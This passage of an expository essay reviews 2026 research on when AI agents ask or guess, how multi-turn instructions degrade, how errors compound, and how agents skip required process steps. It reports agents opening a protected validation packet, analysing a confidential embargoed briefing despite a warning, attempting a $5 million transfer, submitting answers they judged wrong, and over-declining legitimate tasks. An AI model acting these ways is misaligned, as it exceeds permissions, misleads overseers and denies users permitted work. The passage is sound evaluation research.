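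The zero for missing constraints needs even more caution. In the meeting task, the full version forbids the agent to open a protected profile and a validation packet. The version without constraints drops the ban, removes the warnings from the tool descriptions, and adds advice to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is doing what the request suggests, and a new employee might well do the same. The experiment is good evidence that agents will finish a job while breaking a rule they can't see, but weaker evidence of how often they would miss a rule that a careful colleague could infer.

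### Early guesses that persist

People often supply the missing details later in the conversation. For language models, it matters a great deal whether the details arrive together or one at a time, though under Bayes' rule the same facts would lead to the same probabilities either way.

Laban and colleagues split 600 complete instructions, drawn from six kinds of task, into pieces that a simulated user revealed at most one per message. In one example, the user first asks when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, then says in later messages how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt. Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than with the complete instruction. When the models received all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

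When an instruction was spread over several messages, the models mainly became less reliable. Their best attempts were about 16% worse, while the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models answer too early, fill in unknown details with assumptions and then rely on their own earlier answers. An agent's first draft stays in the context, and the agent may treat it as evidence of what the person wants. For example, an agent might start on a two-page summary for the board, then learn that the board has to choose between two sites, and just add a line about the sites to its summary. Restating every detail in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 93% when it had the complete instruction from the start.

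Newer models do better, though how much depends on the test. When Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward, the loss shrank to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tried a milder version in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, in which the user adds details only twice. GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 96% on school maths problems, but from 65% to 46% on search tasks. When the user also revised details and switched tasks, its maths score fell to 80.5%.

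Part of the remaining problem is that old instructions still have some influence on an agent after the person withdraws them. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a correct statement of the final request at the end of such conversations. The agents improved, but still did worse than when they received the request in a single message.

This doesn't look like a fixed limit of language models. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a self-training method that closed 75 to 100% of the gap by using conversations of this kind.

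### Learning from past decisions

Many organisations already have a large stock of examples in their records of past decisions. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, turned such records into explicit rules at a large delivery company, where auditors decide appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. They worked in four steps:

1. Software recorded the screens, clicks and typing of two expert auditors, which gave 555 cases.
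2. A model converted the recordings into 476 usable records of what each auditor consulted, noticed and concluded.
3. A language model drew up a rulebook from these records.
4. The team ran the rules on cases with known outcomes and grouped the errors by cause: a missing rule, a wrong rule or two rules in conflict. They then corrected each group and checked that the correction hadn't spoiled cases that were right before.

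The first rulebook didn't help: five models averaged 69.2% with it and 70.3% without any rules. The team found what was missing over eight rounds of correction. For example, the audit system displays a parcel's current liability code, which a reviewer may have just changed, so the code can't show the original decision. A "C:" at the start of a reviewer's comment means approval, but this isn't documented. The auditors followed such conventions without thinking about them. This is a modest kind of tacit knowledge, which was missed in a first reading of the examples and which the team found by studying errors.

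It is less clear that the rules improved decisions. The company ran them as an ordinary program, without a language model, and the program was right in 77.3% of 1,462 new cases, while approving every appeal would have been right in 76.6%. The program does correctly reject some appeals. But on a separate set of 139 cases it scored 74.1%, while Claude Opus without any rules scored 82.7%. On the main set of 993 cases, the program did better, scoring 79.6% to Claude Opus's 43.8%.

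Records like these also have gaps. They show what an auditor clicked and typed, but a model reconstructed the reasoning in them. They omit phone calls and conversations with colleagues. The method also treats the experts' decisions as correct, even when they are wrong.

The kitchenware shop would face the same limits if it used the manager's past decisions to work out what "be flexible" means. The agent might learn that long-standing customers usually got a late refund. But it would see only the cases that reached the manager, not those that staff had refused or settled themselves. If most of the customers in the records had also threatened a bad review, the agent couldn't tell whether the manager was rewarding loyalty or avoiding trouble.

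## When agents ask and when they guess

When neither the instruction nor past decisions make clear what a person wants, the agent can ask. Each question takes someone's time and delays the work, so an agent that asked about everything would be of little use. In most tests, though, agents ask too little more often than too much, guessing when a short question would have prevented a failure.

### What a question is worth

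Asking pays when

L(guess) − L(answer) > c

Here L(guess) is the expected loss if the agent acts on the most likely interpretation, L(answer) is the expected loss once it has a reply, and c is the loss from asking the question. All three must be measured in the same unit, such as minutes of work.

Suppose an instruction has two readings, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. A wrong guess wastes 60 minutes, while asking takes 5 and settles which reading is right. Guessing the likelier reading wastes 18 minutes on average (0.3 × 60), so the agent should ask. If the probabilities are 97% and 3%, guessing wastes only 1.8 minutes on average and is the better choice. The break-even point is about an 8% chance of being wrong (5/60), and it falls as mistakes waste more time. If a wrong guess wasted ten hours, the agent should ask even if the chance of being wrong were only 3%.

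The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are accurate. An agent that puts its chance of being right at 97% when it is really 70% will guess, expecting to lose an average of 1.8 minutes per job, but will lose 18. Over 100 such jobs it loses 30 hours, while asking every time would have taken just over eight. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a model that can pass a task to a stronger model. A threshold rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it succeeds.

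An agent whose confidence is right on average also needs to know which of its guesses are more likely to be wrong. Suppose it would guess correctly 97% of the time on 50 jobs and 73% of the time on another 50. If it is 85% confident in every guess, it is perfectly calibrated, but under the rule it asks every time, which takes 500 minutes. An agent that could tell the two groups apart would ask only about the less certain jobs and lose 340 minutes, 250 on questions and 90 on wrong guesses. According to Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, recent models are noticeably better calibrated, but their ability to tell which tasks they will solve has not improved consistently.

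The answer also has to change what the agent does. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveller has to arrive could affect the choice, while asking which airline they prefer would only reveal something about the traveller. In the refund case, the promise in the old chat overrides the deadline, so once the agent finds it, asking what the manager meant by "flexible" wouldn't change the refund. The agent also shouldn't ask whether anyone made a promise, because it can look that up. Researchers use the term "selective escalation" for the skill of asking a person only about the gaps that the agent can't close by itself.

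### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested selective escalation in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, using 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. They started with tasks that leading models could usually solve, then planted three to five gaps in each. The 1,131 gaps are of three kinds: missing details (42%), ambiguities (36%) and contradictions (22%). For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. Another is about schools in northern California but names southern ones.

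Many gaps in a request become visible only after the agent starts work. For instance, a request may mention an overall rating, and the agent finds seven rating columns with similar labels in the database. When Trinh and colleagues removed the tools for exploring the database, the share of gaps that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of these gaps.

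The agent can put questions to a tool called ask_human. Behind the tool, a language model compares each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues score the questions on precision, the share that target a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the questions resolve. Ask-F1 combines the two:

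Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, and scores 14.5%. An agent that asks one good question and misses the other four gaps scores 33%. Neither would complete the task, which requires resolving every gap. Ask-F1 also ignores how serious each mistake would be, so it measures how well an agent targets its questions, not whether they were worth asking.

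The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts, first with all the information and then with some of it missing and the ask_human tool available.

| Model | Database, all information | Database, must ask | Software, all information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
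| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

Despite these falls, Claude Opus 4.6 did ask questions, and it resolved 61.2% of the gaps in the database tasks, which have about four each. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four in 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts on 36% of tasks, close to the measured 39.3%. The same calculation for software, where it resolved 34.6% of the gaps, gives 7%, compared with the measured 9.4%. Missing one or two gaps in four is therefore enough to explain most of the collapse on database queries.

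All four models did worse on software. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so many common programming patterns that they fill a gap with a standard solution, and that an undefined business term in a database is easier to recognise as a gap.

### Missed gaps and ignored warnings

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures, and each family of models had a typical pattern.

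The GPT models mostly acted on **confident wrong beliefs**. In one run, GPT-5.4 decided that "stable economic conditions" referred to a column called "economic_resilience" and queried it, even though the notes supplied with the database stated that the column did not exist. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task. Giving them the ask_human tool barely changed how they failed, because they usually didn't recognize that they were missing information.

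Claude Opus 4.6 more often **noticed the problem and submitted a wrong answer anyway**. In some database tasks, it reasoned that the request was impossible, then submitted an empty result. Even with ask_human available, this pattern accounted for eight of the 20 failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or invented information, though 20 cases are too few for a reliable percentage.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broad, imprecise questions about the databases, and only 35.6% of them targeted a gap. It resolved almost as many gaps as Claude Opus 4.6 but interrupted the person more often, averaging 6.6 questions per task compared with Claude's 4.5.

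Like HiL-Bench, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found that agents carry on despite a known problem. It tested coding agents that faced a persistent fault. In 98.6% of runs without a tool for handing over to a person, the agents gathered enough evidence of the fault. This took about 7.5 steps on average, after which they made another 39 tool calls. About a third continued to the 80-step limit. Adding the tool made agents stop sooner, but encouraging them to use it created a risk that they would hand over faults they could have fixed.

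### Safe results that come from luck

An agent that never asks can still avoid harm if it guesses right. To separate luck from judgement, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, built 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and decline or ask about the other. It must handle both correctly to score, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets zero. The 17 models averaged 80.6% on the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% on those where they should have declined or asked. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

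A single verb can make an instruction ambiguous. "Finalize" could mean saving a document or sending it, "reconcile" could mean writing a report or placing orders, and "clear" could mean archiving or deleting. Liu and colleagues looked closely at five cases of ambiguous wording, and no model pointed out the ambiguity in any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 took "finalize" to mean "save", which did no harm and would pass a check for harmful actions. But the model showed no sign of having noticed that the word had two possible meanings, so it might just as easily send the next document.

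In another case, three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal account and failed only because the simulated balance was too low. Liu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate different kinds of failure, so they don't show how often chance stops an agent in this way.

Under the decision rule, an agent should hold back more readily when its action would change something, but the models didn't. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that involved an action such as sending an email, and on 61.8% of requests for information only. This agrees with the earlier finding that coding agents acted almost as often on shared live systems as elsewhere.

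In some tasks, the warning appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool had returned the warning before the agent went ahead. An agent can have a warning in its context without recognising what it means, so this figure doesn't prove that the agents knowingly ignored it. Occasionally they did, as when GPT-5.4 noted that a jury briefing was confidential and embargoed, then analysed it anyway.

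Sometimes the agent has every fact and still needs permission, as with the supervisor's approval for the $240 refund. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models that recognise they need permission also ask for it. Ten models first judged proposed actions, such as deleting a file, in 48 scenarios. They could choose to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They then received the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. All ten asked less often when carrying out the tasks than when judging the actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question.

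We can't identify the cause from this comparison, because the second version also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission. But the comparison does show that a model's answer about when to ask is a poor guide to what it will do.

Agents do much better with written rules. When a stated policy settled whether to ask, the three models that Pochampally tested were right at least 97% of the time. The shop can therefore expect an agent to seek approval for refunds above $200, as its policy requires, but has less reason to expect the agent to consult the manager about an unusual request that no rule covers.

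### Instructions and training

The simplest remedy is to tell agents to ask, but this can make some of them worse. Liu and colleagues added a paragraph telling agents to check each request for ambiguity and never guess missing details. Gemini 3 Flash, which had tended to act too readily, then got 62.9% of pairs right, up from 40.1%. Claude Opus 4.7, which already held back often, fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it now declined or queried 41% of the tasks it should have done.

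The harness also affects whether agents ask. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in the harnesses that programmers use. With default settings, Codex passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code 3%, partly because some harnesses discourage or block questions once the agent has started writing code. Better instructions and an extra tool for asking questions raised Codex's pass rate to 53%, but Claude Code's only to 15%.

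Codex responded strongly to being told that it must ask. Claude Code improved more when told that answers implied by the existing code weren't good enough. That rule suits HiL-Bench, where the code never contains the answer, but in ordinary work it would lead the agent to ask questions it could have answered itself.

Training can do more than instructions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning. Ask-F1 gives only one score at the end of a task, so they split it into smaller rewards. The model received 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

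With these numbers, a useful question in a task with four gaps adds 0.55 to the score (0.3 plus 0.25), so asking raises the expected score if the question has more than about a 15% chance of targeting a new gap. A developer who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty.

Trinh and colleagues trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks per domain. Both versions asked better questions and solved more tasks. Each also improved in the other domain, though by less than in its own. This suggests that the model learned something general about noticing gaps in tasks, although both domains are technical and the researchers wrote the gaps to the same criteria.

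The reward depends on knowing where the gaps are. Huang and colleagues avoid this in CLEAT by measuring whether a question helps. From the same point in a conversation, they let the agent continue several times on its own and several times after asking a particular question. The value of the question is

g = Q − V

where Q is the expected result if the agent asks and V is the expected result if it proceeds. V includes the benefit of any questions that the agent would have asked later anyway. A small controller learns to predict g, while the agent itself trains on the same runs. In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero.

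The value of a question changes during training because the agent gets better both at using answers and at managing without them, so Huang and colleagues kept measuring it. When they stopped updating the controller early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

CLEAT had the best average score in all ten test settings with Qwen3-4B, a small model. In a travel-planning test, it raised the score from 26.7% to 63.7%, while the next best method reached 50.5%. In telecoms support, its lead was under one point, which could be due to chance.

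Huang and colleagues also tried guiding the training by how much an answer would reveal about the user. This produced worse results than no guidance in airline and telecoms support, perhaps because informative questions used up turns that the agent needed for the work. Even with CLEAT, the agent resolved every missing point in only 35% of requests in a test of incomplete questions.

### Results on newer models

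Newer models do much better on HiL-Bench. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 79.7%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra 65.3%, compared with 38.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.7% for GPT-5.4. The original paper gave Claude Opus 4.6 only 24% across both domains, so the leaderboard's scores are comparable only with one another.

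The improvement within the list is too large to be due to chance. Some of it may come from training on similar tasks, since two-thirds of HiL-Bench is public and Trinh and colleagues published their training method.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, is less encouraging. It gave agents 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling vehicles or staff, in which a person knows facts that aren't in the records. Software that calculates the best plan determines which of these facts affect it. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan, and vehicle 2 by 10:40, which doesn't.

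GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores 62.3% on the HiL-Bench leaderboard, planned almost perfectly when it had every fact, but when it had to ask for missing facts, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. On 17 of the larger tasks, it asked roughly 11 questions per task yet learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52% of the relevant facts and 32 to 41% of similar facts that made no difference. They were poor at working out which answers could change the plan. An agent could work this out by drafting a plan and checking which assumptions would break it if they were wrong.

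### People without a ready answer

These experiments may overstate how useful asking is, because each gap has an answer that somebody can supply immediately. HiL-Bench includes a gap only if it has a single, exact resolution. Real clients may not know what they want. The shop's manager may never have decided what "flexible" covers, and somebody who asks for a report "suitable for the board" may not know what that means until they read a draft.

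Even people who know the answer may not give it. Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the person with the missing facts, and gave them notes containing the answers. When a plan was wrong, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from a language model playing the same part. The participants weren't experts in the work. Experienced dispatchers might explain more, but would have to remember the facts without notes.

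Other people ask for the wrong thing because they have misjudged their own problem. *XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026) gives the example of somebody who wants to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes, when the cupcakes are too warm. An agent could ask how thick the frosting should be and get a clear answer that doesn't help.

If the person's answer is unreliable, L(answer) in the decision rule is no longer zero. In the 70/30 example, guessing loses 18 minutes. If the person's answer is right 85% of the time, acting on it loses 9 minutes on average, so the question saves 9 minutes and is still worth the 5 minutes it takes. If the answer is right only 75% of the time, the question saves 3 minutes and isn't worth asking. A rough outline of each version might then work better.

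HiL-Bench gives no credit for helping people in this way, and it treats very broad questions as irrelevant. In the planning test, "any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, though a real dispatcher might well answer it. The tests are harder than real work in this respect, and their scores may understate the ability of agents that begin with open questions.

The evidence that agents ask too little mostly holds despite the objection. Many real gaps have definite answers, such as a date, a threshold or which of two files to use, and the agents in HiL-Bench often failed to ask even though they could have got a correct answer immediately. Those gaps would have been no easier to notice if the clients had been less helpful.

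The evidence for the remedies is weaker. Trinh and colleagues trained their model with a tool that always had the answer, and Huang and colleagues used simulated users whose goals didn't change. Both methods reward questions that a person can answer straight away. Muse Wonder's high score is good evidence that it would ask how quick a pit stop has to be, but not that it could help the manager decide when to make an exception for a loyal customer.

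## How conditional steps go wrong

An agent can choose the wrong branch even when the rules are explicit and it doesn't need to ask anyone. Apart from the manager's note, the kitchenware shop's returns policy settles the espresso customer's case, but only if the agent checks the right facts in the right order.

### Four ways to get one refund wrong

As a decision tree, the policy has five steps:

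1. If staff promised the customer a return in writing, choose a cash refund and go to step 5.
2. If the machine is faulty and arrived no more than 90 days ago, choose a cash refund and go to step 5.
3. If it arrived no more than 30 days ago, choose a cash refund and go to step 5.
4. If she belongs to the loyalty scheme and it arrived no more than 60 days ago, choose store credit and go to step 5. Otherwise, refuse.
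5. If the amount is above $200, get a supervisor's approval. Then pay.

The customer has a written promise, so the correct route is step 1 and then step 5. An agent can leave this route in four ways:

| Error | What the agent does | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| It never checks a condition | Looks up the delivery date and her membership, but doesn't search the old chats | Store credit |
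| It misreads a condition | Takes "it doesn't work in my new kitchen" to mean a fault, when the machine is too tall for the shelf | Cash, under the wrong rule |
| It applies an exception in the wrong order | Has read the promise, but tries the loyalty rule first, finds that it fits and stops there | Store credit |
| It doesn't go back | Offers store credit, learns of the promise from her reply and adds $20 to the offer | $260 in store credit |

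The misreading happens to produce the right payment, so anyone who checked the customer's account would find nothing wrong. But the shop may now send a working machine for repair.

After an agent takes the wrong branch, every later step can look correct, because the agent bases each one on what it has already decided. Suppose it has wrongly chosen store credit. It works out the right amount, names the right account, quotes the 60-day rule accurately and asks the supervisor, who sees a loyalty member on day 44 and approves. The agent's only mistake was not running a search, which produced no error message.

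*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in database work. An agent builds an intermediate table but forgets to exclude deleted records. It reuses the table in every later analysis, so all the totals are too high, even if each later query is correct.

Across more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, planning errors were among the main causes of failure. An agent may divide a job badly or take steps in the wrong order, for instance by deleting a database's backup before the transfer to a new system has finished. Such errors often come early and become harder to undo as the agent builds on them. An AI judge sorted the failures by cause. Its labels for 40 of them closely matched a human annotator's, but two human annotators agreed less closely with each other, so the boundaries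 between causes are unclear.

### What the arithmetic predicts

If an agent makes twelve decisions and gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all twelve right in 0.95^12 of cases, or 54%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a general formula. If p is the accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to s after H steps:

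H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per decision | Chance that all twelve are right | Decisions until the chance of a flawless run falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 7 |
| 95% | 54% | 14 |
| 99% | 89% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 |

If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 99%, it can handle chains about five times as long with the same overall chance of success. This compounding explains today's failures on branching work, and it is also a reason to expect fast improvement.

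Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2^10, or 1,024, ways, and 50 test cases cover less than 5% of them. A test set that small can still catch many mistakes, because many of them depend on only a few conditions. If an agent always errs when three particular answers coincide, 50 random cases have a 99.9% chance of including that combination. If the mistake requires seven particular answers, the chance is about 32%. Agents also don't make the same mistake on every run, so a tester has to repeat each case, as is done for pass^k.

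A decision tree can have fewer paths than there are combinations of conditions, because one answer can make other conditions irrelevant. If the customer has a written promise, it doesn't matter whether the machine is faulty or whether she is a member. For a purchase on day 44, the sixteen combinations of the four conditions reduce to seven paths.

Testing only those seven is safe for ordinary code, which never evaluates a condition it doesn't need. But a language model may have the customer's membership in its context even when it is irrelevant. The model might then honour promises to everyone except members, and only a test case with both a promise and a membership would reveal this.

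### Whether errors are independent

The 54% figure is correct only if the decisions are independent. If they aren't, an agent that is 95% accurate on each of twelve decisions could complete anywhere from 40% to 95% of its runs without a mistake. It would complete 40% if no run contained more than one mistake, and 95% if all the mistakes fell in the same runs.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) compared a model of this kind with real results from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would spend on the task, so its success rate has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance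 of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model, which assumes a constant failure rate, fitted METR's 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes, so the model predicts 80% success on tasks of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks are made up of steps, that failing any step fails the whole task, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

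In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A newer analysis had fitted a more flexible curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and λ sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. k was below 1 for every agent, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

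The change matters most for short tasks that have to succeed almost every time. With a constant failure rate, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 99% of 52-second tasks. With a k of 0.6, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 3 seconds. Ord warns that other curves fit equally well and give very different estimates for tasks this short.

The failure rate per step can fall during a task even if agents don't become more reliable as they work, as Zhao (2026) shows mathematically in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent fails 1% of the steps in easy tasks and 20% in hard ones. On the first step, the average failure rate is 10.5%. By the eleventh, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the remaining runs is only 3%, although no task became easier. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote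 in 2025.

Zhao also ran a direct test, using chains of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The first 24 steps of a 48-step chain were identical to a 24-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short chain but 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second small model showed a larger drop. Much of the drop seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the long chain's prompt.

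These chains had no branches, and larger models may be more consistent. But the result is evidence against assuming that an agent's chance of getting a decision right stays at 95%. An agent that handles a one-page policy well may apply the same rules less reliably when they are part of a ten-page policy.

Wang and colleagues found that success held up fairly well as they added the first subtasks, then collapsed. This also departs from the simple model, in which a constant failure rate would produce the steepest losses at the start.

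### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether an agent's mistakes make further mistakes more likely. In their task, which needs no planning, the model receives a word each turn, looks up its number in a list and adds that number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning first, was nearly always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes.

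The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. The more wrong totals the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The largest models remained almost perfect with a correct history, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model partly continues the pattern in its context, which in this case is a pattern of mistakes.

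Models that reason before answering largely did not show this effect. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing older turns from the context helped models that don't reason, but this works only when the agent doesn't need the information in those turns. Telling models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

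Reasoning models can build on a mistake in more ways in real tasks than when keeping a running total. Sinha and colleagues also read notes on failed runs from three agent tests and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures looked like cases of this. In one failed run, an agent kept rewording a product search and paging through irrelevant results. The notes aren't enough to establish that the earlier errors caused the later ones, since a task that is hard at step 5 may still be hard at step 6.

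Errors that lead to more errors make recovery less likely. In the refund case, the customer's reply about the promise gives the agent a chance to return to step 1, but its own offer of store credit is still in the context. These further errors don't lower the 54% figure, because a run with one mistake has already failed to get all twelve decisions right.

### Right results, missing steps

Agents often skip steps even in runs that end well. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields. A language model plays the customer, while the agent looks up records, prepares a draft and asks the customer to confirm it. Each run gets separate marks for outcome (whether the final record is right) and process compliance (whether the agent followed the required steps and rules).

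In one banking example, a customer orally reports a payment error to a bank that requires written confirmation. Under US rules, the bank must tell the customer about this requirement and give the address for sending the confirmation. An agent that never mentions the requirement fails to follow the process, even if it files the same dispute as an agent that does.

| Field | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
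|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.29% | 5.71% |
| Government benefits | 84.29% | 4.29% |
| Insurance | 80.71% | 17.86% |
| Utilities | 75.71% | 26.43% |
| Telecoms | 67.14% | 26.43% |
| Healthcare | 13.57% | 2.14% |
| All | 69.29% | 13.81% |

In banking, 132 of 140 runs ended with the right record, but only eight of those also followed the rules. A bank that checked only its records would think the agents were nearly perfect, and it might also choose the wrong model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1 both reached the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 reached it while following the rules in 21.67% of runs, compared with 13.33% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

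Programs checked 53 rules about permissions and the order of steps, and agents broke 35 of them at least once. Yu and colleagues single out an insurance rule that requires the agent to read the policy summary before it checks whether the person reporting a claim has the authority to do so. Agents broke this rule in 47 of the 466 runs in which they reached the right outcome through a faulty process. In one of these runs, GPT-5.4 mini read the summary and filed the correct request with the customer's confirmation, but never checked the person's authority. The order comes from an institution's working procedure, and the regulations that Yu and colleagues cite don't prescribe it.

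Most of the gap between the two marks depends on an AI judge's decisions. In 329 of the 466 runs, the only reason for failing on process was that the judge found a fault, such as a missing disclosure or an unsupported promise. Programs found a broken rule in the other 137, which is still 24% of all runs with the right outcome.

A human expert confirmed 83 of the judge's 87 fail verdicts on one model's runs, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the gap. However, Yu and colleagues had used those same runs to refine the judge. The expert was a software engineer, and a failed check doesn't prove that a real bank would have broken the law. The process mark is also strict, because a single minor fault fails a run.

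*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results without using an AI judge to mark the agents. The researchers turned manuals of up to 16,644 words into 285 tasks, and a program checks the agent's list of tool calls for each task. A language model wrote these checks and separately wrote a formal model of the manual, and a logic program searched for contradictions between the two. In one example, an employee wants a monitor that the company has in stock. The agent must check the inventory and then assign a warehouse worker to fetch the monitor, and must not order a new one.

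Six models attempted each task five times and failed 10,895 checks. Two kinds of omission made up 76% of these failures. In one, the agent never made a required call. In the other, a rule required a step to come before or after another step, called the anchor, and the agent never performed the anchor. For example, if an agent assigns the warehouse worker without ever checking the inventory, the inventory check is the missing anchor.

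Pure omissions probably account for somewhat less than 76%. The figure includes some misread conditions, because a call with the wrong details counts as missing, and one forgotten step can fail several checks. Even so, the figure suggests that steps in the wrong order are a smaller problem than steps an agent never takes correctly.

Weaker models also tended to change a record before reading any. Qwen3.6 never did this in the airline and retail tasks, where it was the best of the six models. Anand and colleagues suggest that developers could train other models to read first.

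### Short rules with every fact to hand

Agents do far better when a rule is short and the request identifies the facts they need. In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested six models on data from ultrasonic welding, a method used in battery assembly. In one task, the agent has to find the first weld in a list of eight for which monitoring software doesn't class the welding tool as "new". It must load the data for each weld, read the result and apply the rule.

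Each model attempted six such tasks three times. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's o4-mini were right in 71 of 72 attempts. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which are older and have no reasoning mode, were right in 19 of 36. The Claude models had reasoning turned off, so reasoning alone does not explain the difference.

The tools contributed a lot to the older models' failures. The software keeps only the most recently loaded weld in memory. GPT-4.1 often loaded all eight in one turn, read only the last and then named the first weld on the list. When Ajenifujah and colleagues limited it to one tool call per turn, its score rose from 25 correct answers in 60 attempts to all 60. A company that saw only the first score might have concluded that the model couldn't follow the rule.

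Even a short rule can leave a term undefined. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to pick the most worn of eight welds, choosing the first on the list if there was a tie, but the rule didn't define a tie. Five of the welds had an almost exactly 100% probability of being worn. In a test with reworded prompts, the model gave the wrong answer in 9 of 27 attempts because it treated a difference of about three billionths as breaking the tie. Most engineers would probably have ignored a difference that small.

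These results support giving current agents short, explicit rules, particularly when a tool supplies all the facts they need. DelegationBench also supported using written rules about asking permission. But a factory may need more certainty than this experiment provides. Although the three Claude models made no mistakes in 54 attempts, their true failure rate could still be about 5%.

The rules in CXBench are explicit too, yet agents often break them, probably because a customer who reports a payment error doesn't remind the agent to mention the written confirmation, whereas the welding question includes both the condition and the items to check. Unless the espresso customer mentions the promise herself, her request is more like the bank customer's.

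### Putting the branches in code

If a rule is explicit enough for an agent to follow reliably, a programmer can usually write it as ordinary code, which follows it every time. Ajenifujah and colleagues calculated all their correct answers with a short script. Unlike such code, an agent can handle requests in everyday language without a separate program for each one.

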